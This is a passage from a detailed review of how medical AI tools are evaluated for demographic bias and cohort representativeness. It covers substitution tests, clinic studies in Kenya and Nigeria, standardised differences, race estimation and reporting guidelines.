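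A model that changes one answer in seven after a harmless rewording is unreliable for everyone, which is a serious problem. But fairness between groups depends more on the direction of the changes than on their number. If 7% of a group's answers shift towards more care and 7% towards less, the group gets the same amount of care overall, though some members get worse advice.

### Results on newer models

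The most thorough null result concerns pain, which doctors have long undertreated in Black patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight identities, covering four races and both sexes. Some versions stated race and sex, while others gave only a name, although pronouns still revealed sex in the clinician-written cases.

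None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a 10-point scale. Six comparisons passed a less strict test within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The evidence on opioids is less precise. Even with thousands of answers on Young and Matthews' own six cases, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible.

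The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. For the same White man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. One model rated White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, mostly because of its low ratings for a single name, Greg Baker. Its ratings for the other White man's name were ordinary. If the test had used only one name per group, this quirk would have looked like a racial difference.

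Young and Matthews asked for very short answers in a fixed format, and many of the models they tested were smaller or older than the ones leading companies now promote. Longer conversations could reveal differences that don't appear in such short answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care on ChatGPT Health's responses, but their results are too imprecise to be very reassuring. Several of the researchers had worked on the Omar study, so reluctance to find bias probably doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect.

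The results for emergency triage are less favourable. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps between groups defined by both sex and race. Young and Matthews also describe an audit in which Jarrett and colleagues judged changes in priority against patients' actual outcomes. Homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, frequent visits and age led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

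Omar and colleagues' finding that models answer differently when a patient is described as homeless therefore has the best support from later work. Their finding on race looks weaker for newer models, at least in pain treatment. Their results for scans and mental health assessments remain open, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only urgency, and Young and Matthews tested only pain treatment.

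Context can change the advice even where race and sex apparently don't. In borderline cases, the share of answers in which ChatGPT Health changed its advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

### When a difference is justified

The main objection to these tests is that some differences in a model's answers are medically justified, and a model that always gave the same answer would be worse. Chest pain is more worrying at 70 than at 30, and abdominal pain raises different possibilities in a woman who could be pregnant. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed because they have nowhere safe to recover.

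Researchers have tried several ways to separate justified from unjustified differences:

- **Removing cases where the detail matters.** Gourabathina and colleagues did this for gender. It is simple, but it leaves less obvious differences, such as how common a disease is in each sex. Young and Matthews kept a case of sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black Americans, and then confirmed that excluding it did not alter their conclusions.
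- **Setting the right answer in advance.** Ramaswamy and colleagues' physicians drew on 85 guideline citations and marked half the cases as borderline, with two acceptable levels of urgency. Of the changed answers after a relative played down the symptoms, 94% were still acceptable. This shows which changes are clearly wrong, but it could miss a model that always gives one group the less urgent of two acceptable answers.
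- **Asking clinicians the same altered questions.** *The MedPerturb Dataset* compares models with clinicians in this way. But clinicians can be biased too. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.
- **Using patients' outcomes.** Jarrett and colleagues' approach comes closest to measuring harm, though outcomes depend partly on the care that patients received. If a hospital neglected a group, its bad outcomes could look like higher medical risk.

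The size of a difference also helps show whether it is justified. Higher rates of depression among LGBTQIA+ people could justify a modest increase in mental health assessments, but the sixfold increase in Omar and colleagues' study would be justified only if LGBTQIA+ patients needed assessment about six times as often as other patients with the same emergency. The income result is even harder to defend. A doctor may reasonably discuss the cost of a scan with a poor patient, but income doesn't change whether the scan is medically useful.

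### Other languages and questions from the public

There is much less evidence on language. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds phrases such as "Requires interpreter at triage" to otherwise identical cases. This tests how a model responds to being told about a language barrier, but not whether it understands a patient who writes in Spanish or in halting English, because the symptoms are still described in clear medical English. The same limitation applies to Jarrett and colleagues' null result for language.

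*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and fewer by education. Chinese models can evidently have similar problems, but the study did not compare the same patient in two languages. That comparison would require real messages from people with limited English and a clinician's account of what each person meant.

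Studies of health literacy have resembled ordinary use more closely. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having one of ten medical problems. They randomly assigned some to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Everyone then listed the conditions they suspected and decided what to do.

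| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written case | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Performance fell by about 26 points between the written case and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. People without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition than those with one, and about as good at choosing what to do.

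Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

AI-simulated patients, like those in Gourabathina and colleagues' conversations, were a poor substitute for real people. They identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did badly on different scenarios than real people did.

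All the participants spoke English and had signed up to an online research platform, so probably few of them had poor literacy or little experience with computers. People with those difficulties might well leave out more when describing their symptoms. But the participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone with a real headache may describe it better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

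### Combining these tests with a telehealth cohort

A telehealth company could run a substitution test by taking 500 transcripts of its archived visits, changing the patient's age, sex, housing or insurance in each, and comparing the AI's advice before and after. The test would cover people who almost never appear in the company's records, such as homeless patients, while using complaints from real visits. The company would also need to reword the transcripts without changing the patient's details, to measure how much the advice varies with wording alone.

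The test would detect only one kind of unfairness, in which the AI treats the same description differently because of who the patient seems to be. Because it keeps the symptoms the same, it would miss problems that arise when a disease causes different symptoms in different groups. An AI could get a perfect score and still miss heart attacks in older patients who have confusion instead of chest pain.

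Changing the patient's details in a transcript would not show who gives up during the intake questions or what patients forget to mention. Rewriting a 30-year-old's transcript to say that she is 80 does not add the seven medicines, poor eyesight and slow typing that an actual 80-year-old might have. Even if the AI's advice changes, the effect on health remains unknown, because some patients would ignore a suggestion to stay at home, while others would follow it and get worse. Only follow-up of real patients can show how many are in each group.

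## African patients: remote consultations and clinics in Nairobi

Developers often present medical AI as an answer to the shortage of doctors, as Doctronic's researchers did. The shortage is worst in places very different from those American telehealth serves. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, instead of a doctor.

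American results could understate or overstate how much a medical AI would help African patients. An AI that only matches an American doctor might still be a large improvement on the care a Kenyan patient gets now, but its advice may assume tests, drugs and diseases that are common in the United States and not in Kenya. Most of the African studies also concern a different task, in which the AI advises health workers rather than patients.

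### Fifty cases sent to American volunteers

The closest African counterpart to the American telehealth studies, *International Telemedicine Program* (Hart, 2026), covers only 50 past cases. They came from an aid programme run by an American charity, in which about 1,350 African clinicians can send written cases to more than 100 volunteer doctors, mostly in the United States, who reply in writing. Hart entered the cases into OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, and compared its answers with the volunteers' original replies.

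The 50 cases were a convenience sample, so they may not resemble the programme's other cases. Hart also required clear documentation and excluded cases that were too ambiguous to categorise, which are plausibly those where health workers most need help. The paper doesn't report the patients' ages, sexes or illnesses, although the programme's form has fields for demographic details. The countries are also unclear, because Hart calls the health workers African in some places and Kenyan in others.

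| Element present in the answer | OpenEvidence | Volunteer doctors |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible diagnoses or a working diagnosis | 82% | 24% |
| Next steps in diagnosis | 100% | 84% |
| Immediate treatment | 100% | 58% |
| Warning signs | 52% | 8% |
| Concerns about follow-up | 74% | 18% |

These figures measure only whether each element was present, so an answer with five wrong diagnoses would score as well on the first row as one with the correct diagnosis. Hart is the only author and does not mention independent or blinded reviewers.

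The doctors and OpenEvidence also seem to have had different tasks. The doctors were answering a colleague's question, and in seven cases the colleague only wanted to know whether an initial assessment was correct, so a brief confirmation may have been enough. OpenEvidence received the case description with no further instructions, so a comprehensive answer was reasonable.

Hart concludes that the doctors' advice was better suited to local conditions. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it, and the paper includes no patient outcomes and no example of unsuitable advice. Volunteers in Massachusetts may not know what a Kenyan clinic has in stock either.

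### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health is a private company whose clinics in and around Nairobi handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the clinical officer's notes during an in-person visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

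A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the AI made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Based on the published figures, about 29% of visits with the AI had diagnostic errors, compared with about 35% without it, and about 49% had treatment errors, compared with about 57%.

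Patients whose clinicians had the AI did not clearly do better. Eight days later, 3.8% of them were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Korom and colleagues' raters saw only what clinicians wrote down, and the AI prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the AI and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, though the raters also found fewer wrong medications.

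The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes directly. It enrolled 9,691 people at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and again assigned clinicians at random. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

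After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw results point in the opposite direction, probably because the patient mix differed between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group.

The trial did not show a benefit to patients, but it was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could not rule out a modest benefit. Six Kenyan family doctors rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the AI. Both findings can be true. If about half of treatment plans contain an error but only one patient in fifty has a treatment failure, most of the errors can't be causing failures within two weeks. Coughs and stomach upsets often get better without treatment. So would many complaints at an American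 urgent-care app, where a better diagnosis might also make little difference to how patients feel two weeks later.

The trial found no sign that the AI's effect varied by age or sex, but it recorded only 196 failures, so it could have missed any difference that was not very large.

### Judging the notes and judging the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result of an evaluation can depend on who judges the care plans. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading an AI's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Academic doctors also rated the plans of 59 selected patients from the written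 records.

| Plans judged to contain an error | Patients | Before the AI's comments | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who examined the patients | 450 | 64% | 63% |
| The same doctors, selected patients | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| Academic doctors reading records | 59 | 63% | 48% |

Only the academic doctors saw a clear improvement. Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure, where the academic doctors gave the AI's additional advice more credit. They may have been right about the long-term risks, or the doctors at the clinic may have known that a patient would not follow the plan. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the Doctronic and Cedars-Sinai studies, which also relied on written records.

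Laboratory tests gave little support to the more favourable view. The AI's comments led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each. The health workers, however, reported that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

### Local facts that change the advice

Blood oxygen provides the clearest published example of AI advice that would be reasonable in much of the United States but wrong in Nairobi. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of its tool. The AI had flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. Near sea level, that is at the bottom of the normal range and may deserve a second look. But Nairobi is about 1,800 metres up, where the air is thinner and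 healthy people have lower readings. The error depends on altitude rather than nationality, so the alert would be nearly as misplaced in Denver.

**Disease frequency.** The likelihood that a fever is malaria depends on the place and the month. The Kano study ran in the dry season, when only 2.6% of the patients assessed for malaria had it. The AI's comments led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. The one positive test was dropped by mistake, when a health worker deleted the test and kept the drug after the AI had advised confirming malaria before treating it. The reduction in testing was sensible in the dry season, but the same reduction in the rainy season could miss many more cases. The Nairobi trial provides almost no evidence on malaria, because only 59 of its 9,347 analysed patients were prescribed a drug for it.

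In the safety review, the AI's inappropriate advice often included tests that the clinics did not offer or drugs missing from local lists. Penda later rewrote the AI's instructions to stop it from asking for unavailable tests. Such fixes are specific to a clinic. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* that even a correct recommendation is irrelevant if a rural clinic can't get the drug.

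**National guidelines.** The instructions for Korom and colleagues' tool included summaries of Kenyan guidelines, but clinicians still asked for better coverage of meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Guidelines also affect the reference standard. Nearly three-quarters of the raters in that study were from outside Kenya, and although they knew what the clinics had available, some may have marked a locally correct treatment as an error. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) built an AI around Kenya's newborn protocols and tried it in two public facilities (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*).

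The Penda clinicians wrote their notes in English, so the AI never had to understand a patient speaking Swahili. A chatbot that patients used directly would not have that help. In Rwanda, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers wrote in Kinyarwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses the same collection, notes that one of the five models, the specialised medical model Meditron-70B, could not answer in Kinyarwanda.

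Penda's clinicians write "FGC" in their notes to mean "fair general condition", but the AI once interpreted it as "female genital circumcision". Missing information is a bigger problem than abbreviations. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its laboratory test suggestions moved closer to the doctor's choices. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's. Models newer than GPT-4o have more medical knowledge, but they will still have only what the health worker wrote down.

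The AI's medical knowledge may still have carried over to Kenya. In the safety review, 99% of its answers were in line with local guidelines, although it had not been given them. Mwaniki and colleagues tested five models on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses, and Kenyan family doctors rated the models above local doctors on nine of 11 measures. More than half of those local doctors had under a year's experience, which is typical of the doctors who supervise nurses there but makes it easier for the models to outscore them.

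Advice that occasionally doesn't fit local conditions may matter mostly because it affects clinicians' trust. The safety review judged that 7.8% of the AI's answers contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original plan. Some told interviewers that they lost confidence in the tool after it suggested something they could not do. An American study in which every recommended test is available would not detect this problem.

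### Patients missing from the African studies

The patients in Nairobi were far younger than those in the American studies. In Korom and colleagues' study, their median age was about 21 and a quarter were roughly four or younger, whereas the median age in Doctronic's study was 39. In the later trial, 1.5% of those analysed were over 55. The Boston clinic that tested AMIE mostly sees people over 60 for urgent care, so its results and Penda's provide little evidence about each other's typical patients. Korom and colleagues also found a higher risk of treatment errors in younger patients, a group that the adult-only American cohorts mostly leave out.

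*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes Penda's patients as coming from every income level, including many from informal settlements. But the clinics are urban and private, and everyone in the study had insurance or enough cash for a visit. The clinics also have laboratories, pharmacies and reliable records. Many public clinics lack these, and without them a clinician may be unable to act on good advice.

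Both Penda studies narrowed the group further. Korom and colleagues excluded telemedicine visits, so their results are not evidence about telehealth, even in Kenya. They also excluded 22% of otherwise eligible visits because the patient had not agreed to the use of their data. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival and people who could not be contacted for follow-up, who probably included some of the poorest patients.

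None of these cohorts includes people who never reach a clinic. Even in Hart's, a health worker had to see the patient before writing to a volunteer. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. That is a strong argument for improving care in clinics, which is the purpose of Penda's tool. But because the tool checks a clinician's notes, it can't help the other 40%, who had not reached care.

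The Rwandan community health workers probably come closest to such people, because they work outside clinics. But their questions were simulated requests for advice, so the answers didn't affect any patient's care.

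## Comparing a cohort with its target population

Most of the evaluations so far would be easier to interpret if the researchers had systematically compared their patients with the people they hoped to serve. This comparison isn't very difficult in a retrospective study, because the company or hospital already holds many of the necessary records. It has five steps.

1. Name the target population, with its place, period and age range, before looking at the AI's results. "Adults in California who seek urgent care for a new complaint" is specific enough to check, but "people who lack access to care" is not.
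2. Obtain the target's composition. A service's own records cover its current users, and a census covers a state's residents. A census doesn't record complaints or severity, so those figures have to come from somewhere else, such as a health system's visit records. Both sides of the comparison should count the same thing, either people or visits, over the same age range.
3. Count the patients who drop out at each stage, starting with everyone who opened the app.
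4. Describe the people who dropped out in the same terms as those who stayed.
5. Compare the cohort with the target, one characteristic at a time, using a measure and a threshold chosen in advance.

Researchers most often skip the fourth step. K Health's two studies give detailed counts of the people they excluded but not their demographics. A table comparing the cohort with all visits is a poor substitute because it can make uneven exclusions look small. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits and researchers exclude 100. Patients over 65 made 40% of the excluded visits and 10% of the rest. The exclusions therefore removed 40 of the 130 visits by older patients, nearly a third, but only 7% of the visits by younger ones. The table would show older patients making 13% of all visits and 10% of those in the cohort, which looks like a close match.

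Comparing the target population with all the clinic's patients, and those patients with the cohort, also helps because the two gaps have different remedies. In a hypothetical county that is 48% Hispanic, Hispanic patients might make up 30% of a clinic's visits and 17% of the cohort. Of the 31-point shortfall, 18 points arise because the clinic doesn't attract enough Hispanic patients, and 13 because of the researchers' exclusions. The researchers could recover the 13 points by changing their exclusion rules, but no change to the study would recover the other 18.

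Medical researchers outside AI already make comparisons like these. *Characteristics of eligible patients with knee osteoarthritis accepting versus declining participation* compares people who joined a trial of weight loss versus knee replacement with eligible people who declined. *Comparison of patient, hospitalization and center characteristics* compares two groups of French research centres with all French centres that treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It covers patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and how they entered and left hospital.

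### The standardised difference

Both of those studies measure the gap between groups with the standardised difference. For a proportion, such as the share of women, it is

$$d = \frac{p_C - p_T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_C(1-p_C) + p_T(1-p_T)}{2}}}$$

where $p_C$ is the proportion in the cohort and $p_T$ the proportion in the target. The denominator is a typical standard deviation for the two groups. For a measurement such as age, the numerator is the difference between the two averages. Because the result has no units, researchers can compare an imbalance in age with one in blood pressure, as *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* points out.

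In the AMIE study, women were 68% of the participants and made 74% of the clinic's urgent-care visits. The standardised difference is −0.13, which is the difference between the two proportions (−0.06) divided by the square root of (0.2176 + 0.1924)/2, or 0.453.

*Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* cites a suggestion that an absolute standardized difference below 0.1 indicates a negligible imbalance. By that rule, the AMIE study had slightly too few women, but the imbalance becomes negligible if the eight participants who skipped the survey are excluded.

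| Comparison | Cohort | Target | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, AMIE participants as published | 68% | 74% | −0.13 |
| Women, AMIE participants who completed the survey | 74% | 74% | 0.01 |
| White patients, AMIE participants who completed the survey | 53% | 52% | 0.03 |
| Women, Cedars-Sinai cohort and Los Angeles County | 70% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Hispanic patients, Cedars-Sinai cohort and Los Angeles County | 17% | 48% | −0.71 |

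The age bands in the AMIE study do not match, so the standardised difference for age cannot be calculated exactly. If people aged 50 and over made 65% of the clinic's urgent-care visits, it would be about −0.45.

The 0.1 threshold is only a convention, and the knee study used 0.2, chosen in advance. Neither threshold is directly related to how well an AI performs. In K Health's 2023 study, agreement was about 9 points higher for women than for men. If the share of women in that cohort were six points too low, the overall result would change by only about half a point, even though the standardised difference would be above 0.1. But if 3% of the target population and 2% of the cohort need an interpreter, the standardised difference is only 0.06, which counts as negligible, yet the cohort has a third fewer of the patients whom a text-based AI may serve worst. It seems better to set a stricter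 threshold for characteristics that plausibly affect the AI's accuracy, and to compare raw percentages for small groups.

### Why a non-significant p-value does not show similarity

Many researchers test whether the difference between two groups is statistically significant, and treat a non-significant result as a sign that the groups are alike. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical articles that had to show that treated and untreated patients were comparable. About a fifth reported no check. The rest most often used significance tests, which statisticians widely discourage for this purpose.

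The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. It depends heavily on the number of participants. If 68% of 98 participants are women, compared with 74% at the clinic, the p-value is about 0.2, which is not significant. With 980 participants and the same percentages, the p-value would be below 0.001, although the standardised difference is −0.13 in both cases.

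A small cohort can therefore be badly unrepresentative and still pass the test. Suppose a fifth of the target population is over 65, and a cohort of 40 has only four such patients. That is half the expected number, but the p-value is above 0.1. A very large cohort can fail the test because of a tiny difference. With 102,059 visits, as in K Health's 2023 study, the difference between a cohort that was 75.6% women and a target that was 76.0% women would be statistically significant.

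The test is also less useful because it assesses whether the selection process favours one group in the long run, while the accuracy figure depends on the patients actually selected. A shortage of older patients affects the result just as much if it arose by chance as if the recruitment rules caused it.

Chance does matter when researchers want to explain an imbalance. The French study cites a formula for how large a standardised difference has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

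$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{n_C + n_T}{n_C \, n_T}}$$

Here $n_C$ and $n_T$ are the numbers in the two groups. For 98 participants and 1,452 visits, the formula gives about 0.2. A difference of 0.13 in the AMIE study would therefore have been weak evidence that recruitment discouraged women from taking part. The French researchers still used 0.1 as their threshold for a negligible difference. This is sensible, because a threshold that depended on sample size would be more lenient for small studies.

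### What age, sex and race can miss

Two groups can match closely on age, sex and race but differ in income, language, disability or how ill they are. Comparisons involving telehealth patients also need to consider characteristics that affect access to telehealth. Wang and colleagues list digital literacy, internet access and the cost of the technology among the barriers that can create new inequalities. They criticise PROGRESS, a widely used set of equity characteristics, because it covers place of residence, race, gender and socioeconomic status but not digital infrastructure.

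*AI-Enhanced Predictive Analytics to Optimize Tele-Oncology Implementation in Rural Settings* (Husain, Mullins and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and remote cancer care, describes a study of 1,403 virtual urgent-care visits, 44% of them by rural patients. Urban patients had about twice the odds of choosing video that rural patients did. An AI evaluation that used only that service's video visits would therefore include too few rural patients, and a table of age, sex and race might not reveal the shortage.

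The other study offered remote symptom monitoring to cancer patients at high risk of needing acute care, and 29% enrolled. Acute care was used by 22% of patients who enrolled and 39% of those who did not. The monitoring may have prevented some acute care. But sicker patients may also have been less willing to enrol, in which case a cohort of enrolled patients would be healthier than its demographics suggest.

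A retrospective study can use rough substitutes for some of the missing characteristics. A postcode can be matched to the average income of the patient's neighbourhood, a request for an interpreter indicates limited English, and the number of regular medicines or recent hospital admissions suggests how severe the patient's illness is. These substitutes can be wrong for individuals, since a poor patient can live in a rich neighbourhood, but using them is probably better than assuming that the cohort and the target population are alike.

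A cohort can also match its target population on each characteristic separately but differ in how those characteristics combine. If both are half women and half over 60, the standardised differences for sex and age are zero, yet the cohort could consist entirely of younger women and older men. Researchers should compare at least the combinations they have reason to worry about, such as older patients with limited English.

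### When the record does not include race

Telehealth services often have no record of a patient's race. Clinicians don't need it to treat a sore throat, and extra questions can lead new users to abandon the form. Some patients are asked but prefer not to answer, as in 13.8% of visits in K Health's 2023 study.

Those refusals make the published percentages less certain than they look. Patients recorded as Hispanic made 8.0% of the visits. If the patients who declined to answer were like those who answered, the true figure is about 9.3%. It could range from 8.0%, if none of them were Hispanic, to 21.8%, if all of them were. The upper figure is above the national share of about 19% and very unlikely, but reporting the whole range avoids assumptions about those patients.

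In the United States, health insurers and researchers often estimate missing race from a patient's surname and address. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone with that surname in census data, then updates it using where the patient lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, address}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{address} \mid \text{race})$$

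Suppose half the people with a patient's surname are Black and half are White, and the patient's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The odds that the patient is Black are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

The method works fairly well for Hispanic and Asian patients, many of whom have distinctive surnames. It is less accurate at separating Black from White patients, because the two groups share many surnames and the estimate depends mostly on residential segregation. It will often classify a Black patient in a mainly White suburb as White. It is also poor at identifying Native American and multiracial patients, and it can misclassify people who take a spouse's surname. That last error could be common in telehealth cohorts, which are mostly women.

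Adding up the probabilities gives a reasonable estimate of a whole cohort's makeup, because many of the individual errors cancel out. The errors matter more in a subgroup analysis. Suppose an AI is right for 90% of 800 White patients and 75% of 200 Black patients, and the method labels 60 of the Black patients as White and 40 of the White patients as Black. The AI's accuracy will appear to be 89% for White patients and 78% for Black patients, a gap of 11 points instead of 15. This assumes the mislabelled patients are typical of their own group. If the Black patients labelled White are richer people living in White suburbs, and the AI does better for them, the Black patients still labelled Black will be those for whom it does worse, which would push the measured gap back up.

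The simplest remedy is to ask more patients about their race, but this raises serious privacy concerns. Health companies suffer data breaches, and they can use data on race for marketing or pricing. In a small cohort, a combination such as age, race and postcode may identify a person even without a name. Estimating race instead overrides the choice of patients who declined to give it.

Nobody can check whether an AI treats ethnic groups equally without knowing who belongs to them. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) discusses how this need conflicts with European privacy rules, which may require an exception before a developer can use such data to remove bias. *Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act now provides one, allowing developers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" process data on characteristics such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary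 to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), which amended the act in July, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access and re-use.

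It seems like a reasonable compromise for a telehealth company to ask about race after the visit, make the question optional, explain how the answer will be used, and store it apart from the clinical record. For an evaluation, someone only needs to link the answers to the records long enough to produce totals for each group.

### How often studies publish these figures

Most clinical AI studies report some demographic information, but few report results by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, reviewed 545 studies testing 252 commercial radiology products.

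| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients by sex, age group or race | 392 of 545 | 72% |
| Both the numbers and the AI's performance for at least one such set of groups | 77 of 545 | 14% |
| Performance by sex, where both sexes could have the condition | 59 of 453 | 13% |
| Number of patients by race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8% |
| Both the numbers and performance by race or ethnicity | 8 of 545 | 1.5% |

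Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. Funding from the product's manufacturer also made no detectable difference, so the problem is apparently not just companies hiding bad results.

Other specialties have similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that only 122 of 268 eye studies (46%) from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex. Only four studies met Husain and colleagues' criteria, and none explicitly examined bias or tested an AI across different populations. There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for telehealth, but K Health's 2023 study compared results by race, which only a small minority of radiology studies do.

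When a study gives only an overall result, readers can still work out how badly the AI might have done for a group. Walston and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{lowest possible performance} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{overall performance}}{\text{group's share of the cohort}}$$

which assumes that every error fell on that group. AMIE's list of diagnoses missed the final diagnosis in 10 of 98 cases. About 25 of the participants were Black, so its accuracy for them could have been as low as 60%. Eight were Hispanic, and AMIE could have missed the diagnosis in every one of those cases. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published 90% does not rule it out.

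Publishing separate results would settle such questions only if each group had enough patients. Walston and colleagues estimated that, where one patient in ten has tuberculosis, a study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to measure a detection AI's sensitivity separately for men and women. Only the 140 or so in each group who are ill count towards sensitivity. By similar calculations, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may have been too small. Telehealth studies face the same difficulty with serious illness, which makes up a small share of visits.

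### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Several groups of researchers have published guidelines on what an AI study should report. Four are especially relevant here.

| Guideline | Applies to | What it asks about patients |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together (2024) | Health datasets and the studies that use them | Who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how the AI performs for groups at risk of harm |
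| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | How representative the data are, how patients moved through the study, and performance in key subgroups |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | Where the data came from and, for studies of patient records, the patients' flow and characteristics |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Patients' flow and characteristics, the makeup of the datasets, and algorithmic bias and fairness |

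A telehealth company that followed all four guidelines would publish most of what the five steps require. STANDING Together comes closest to the fourth step, because it covers the people who are missing as well as those who are present. But none of these reporting guidelines sets a maximum acceptable difference between a cohort and its target, and a researcher can satisfy many of the items by admitting that the data are not representative.

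Studies that follow the guidelines can also leave important gaps. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM and published its checklist, but they did not report accuracy by patient group or describe the eligible patients who declined. It is too early to tell whether the guidelines will improve reporting overall, since Walston and colleagues collected their studies in November 2024, before two of the four guidelines existed.

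### US and EU rules in late 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its main advice on testing AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft, dated January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". The draft is nonbinding, and the final version will also be only a recommendation. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

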